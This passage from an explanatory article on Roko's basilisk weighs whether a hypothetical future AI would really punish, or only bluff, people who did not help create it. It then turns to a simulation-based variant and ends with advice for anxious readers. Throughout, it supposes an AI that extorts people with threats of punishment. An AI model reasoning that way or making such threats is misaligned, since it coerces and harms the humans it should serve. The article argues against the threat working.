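Yudkowsky also argued that a blackmailing AI would much rather have people believe its threat and not have to carry it out. He compared this to the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose 400 of Alice's 1,000 targets would pay if she really intended to punish everyone who refused. She would collect $400,000 and spend $300,000 punishing the other 600. Whether this is better than bluffing depends on how many would pay if she were bluffing.

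| People who would pay a bluffer | Profit from bluffing | Profit from really punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| 200 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| None | $0 | $100,000 |

In general, let *h* be the share of targets who would give in to a real punisher and *k* the share who would give in to a bluffer. As before, *G* is what the blackmailer gains when someone gives in and *C* is the cost of a punishment. Really punishing is better than bluffing only if

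*G*(*h* − *k*) > *C*(1 − *h*)

If people can't tell a real punisher from a bluffer, *h* equals *k*, and the agent does better by bluffing if punishing people uses any resources. So even if enough people give in to make the threat profitable, the agent has no reason to carry it out. It would have a reason only if more people gave in to a real punisher than to a bluffer.

If later targets find out that Alice was bluffing, fewer of them pay, but nobody can find out that the basilisk was bluffing until it is too late to withhold their help.

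Someone could tell in advance whether an agent would carry out its threat only by knowing the agent extremely well. In the wiki's example, Bob could tell because he had read Alice's code. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target of this kind of blackmail even if they tried. Raemon, a Less Wrong moderator, agreed in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), arguing that a person vaguely imagining a future AI isn't simulating it. Raemon would want "at least a planet-sized brain" before trying to simulate one.

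This also casts doubt on the first premise. Millions of people could hear a short summary of Roko's argument, but hearing it doesn't give them the kind of knowledge that would make the agent's real intentions matter to their decision.

The worried reader replied that you need to understand only how the agent decides whether to punish, not its whole mind, and that this reasoning may be simple enough for a human to follow. The reader added that if the agent could reject the reasoning as unsound, the human must have been wrong to accept it.

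This is a fair answer to the claim that a human would need a planet-sized brain. But the argument for bluffing is just as simple as the argument for punishing, so a person who can work out why an agent might want to threaten them can also work out why it wouldn't want to spend resources on punishing them. If the agent has a sound argument for bluffing, then by the worried reader's own reasoning, the person was wrong to expect punishment.

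The worried reader's other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that real punishment might make people only slightly more likely to help but still be worthwhile if the agent loses little enough by punishing. A comment on Raemon's article makes the same point. If the agent loses a millionth as much by punishing someone as it gains from one person's help, then *h* needs to exceed *k* by only one in a million.

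According to one reply, the decision theorist Nate Soares had been asked whether a superintelligence could make the chance of its punishing people for ignoring its threat less than 1 in 10²⁴, and he answered, "Flatly: yes." That answer doesn't explain why he was so confident.

A better answer is that someone who reads about the basilisk today sees the same words whether the agent that eventually exists will punish or bluff. Unless something in the reader's reasoning depends on which it will do, not even one person in a million will respond differently, so *h* and *k* are exactly equal and punishment is a waste even if it takes few resources.

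These arguments are not a proof, and according to Less Wrong's wiki, nobody has formally shown which of these decision theories, if any, would give in to blackmail. One reader suggested writing out a simple program that concludes it is being blackmailed in this way, then checking every step of its reasoning. Yudkowsky also said he knew of other obstacles, but he wouldn't describe them in case someone found a way around them, so others can't judge them.

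The argument from bluffing also depends on human limitations. Another reader of Raemon's article agreed that an AI probably can't blackmail humans this way, but worried about what would happen between AIs. Two programs that could inspect each other's code might be able to tell a bluff from a commitment.

### Would it spare people it could never have moved?

The third premise is that the agent will punish people for what they did, regardless of their character. Alice punishes even committed refusers, because sparing them might encourage others to refuse.

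Once the basilisk existed, everyone would already have helped or not, so sparing someone couldn't encourage anyone else to refuse. Roko's version also makes an exception for people who never thought about the threat, whom it could not have influenced. That exception could easily be extended to people who did think about it but would never have given in.

The premise is more plausible if people can predict the agent's policy. If they knew that it spared committed refusers, more of them might try to become committed refusers, which would give the agent the same reason as Alice to make no exceptions. But if people can't predict what the agent will really do, its policy on exceptions influences them no more than its policy on punishment does.

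The group objection therefore defeats one reply to the basilisk, that your own refusal is enough to protect you. If a blackmailer really were going to punish everyone who hadn't helped, and enough other people were going to help it, you couldn't save yourself by being known to ignore threats. The objection doesn't answer the other replies, which are that the agent would have no reason to punish people after the fact, that people can't distinguish a real threat from a bluff, and that you can't know which of several possible agents to obey.

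### What if you are already in a simulation?

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to make the argument without blackmail. Suppose you are wondering whether to help create simulated people who will ask themselves this same question and suffer if they answer no. If somebody else has already answered yes, you might be one of those simulated people, so it would be safer for you to answer yes too.

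To show that this is likely, the author compares two possibilities. In one, the world is as it appears, with about seven billion people, of whom perhaps one in 10,000 has ever asked the question. In the other, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations of people asking it. The author counts the fact that you are asking it now as evidence for the second possibility, by a factor of 10,000, because this would be unusual in the first world but almost certain in the second.

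The calculation uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that you should reason as though you were chosen at random from all observers. Even if you accept it, the answer depends on how likely the simulations seemed to begin with. If you gave them one chance in a billion, the factor of 10,000 raises that to only about one in 100,000.

The same evidence equally supports any theory in which the world is full of people thinking exactly your thoughts, as the author recognises. For example, somebody might have filled the universe with people asking this question to reward those who answer no. The author considers the suffering version more convincing because it explains why anyone would create the simulations. But it explains this only if a great many people were frightened into answering yes, which is the behaviour the argument is supposed to justify.

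The author later doubted the calculation too. Under another way of counting, inspired by a Stuart Armstrong post, exactly one observer is you in either world, so asking the question gives you no evidence about which world you are in. The author didn't know which method was right, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

Yudkowsky's advice to ignore blackmail does not apply to this version. This version also gives the agent running the simulations a reason to punish people, because that agent may fear that it is in a simulation itself. But the agent would need to know what its own simulator wanted, and it would have no better way of finding out than you have.

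One reader suggested countering the threat by promising to create thousands of AIs that would simulate the blackmailer and punish it if it harmed anyone. The author thought this might deter the blackmailer, but objected that it would mean creating intelligent beings in order to punish them, which is what the blackmailer had done wrong.

### Readers who can't stop worrying

The basilisk has distressed some people, including a few who were fairly sure it was nonsense. Roko's original post mentioned someone at Yudkowsky's institute who had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky gave this as one of his reasons for deleting the post. Roko later regretted learning about the ideas that led to the basilisk.

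In 2023, Raemon wrote that about once a month, a new user came to Less Wrong worried about the basilisk or something like it. Other users would explain why it didn't work, and the newcomer would reply with a special case they hadn't covered. Raemon came to think that more explanation rarely helped, because many of these people were caught in a loop of anxiety that further discussion kept going. One commenter had been thinking about the subject for around ten months.

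Raemon's suggestions were mostly practical, such as sleep, exercise and finding something else interesting to think about. Someone who wants to talk it through could ask a friend for one or two conversations, to understand the idea well enough to move on. If the worry persists, a therapist or psychiatrist may help, and one reader added that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade. Raemon knew about a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously, and said they weren't worried about extortion and mostly got on with their daily lives.
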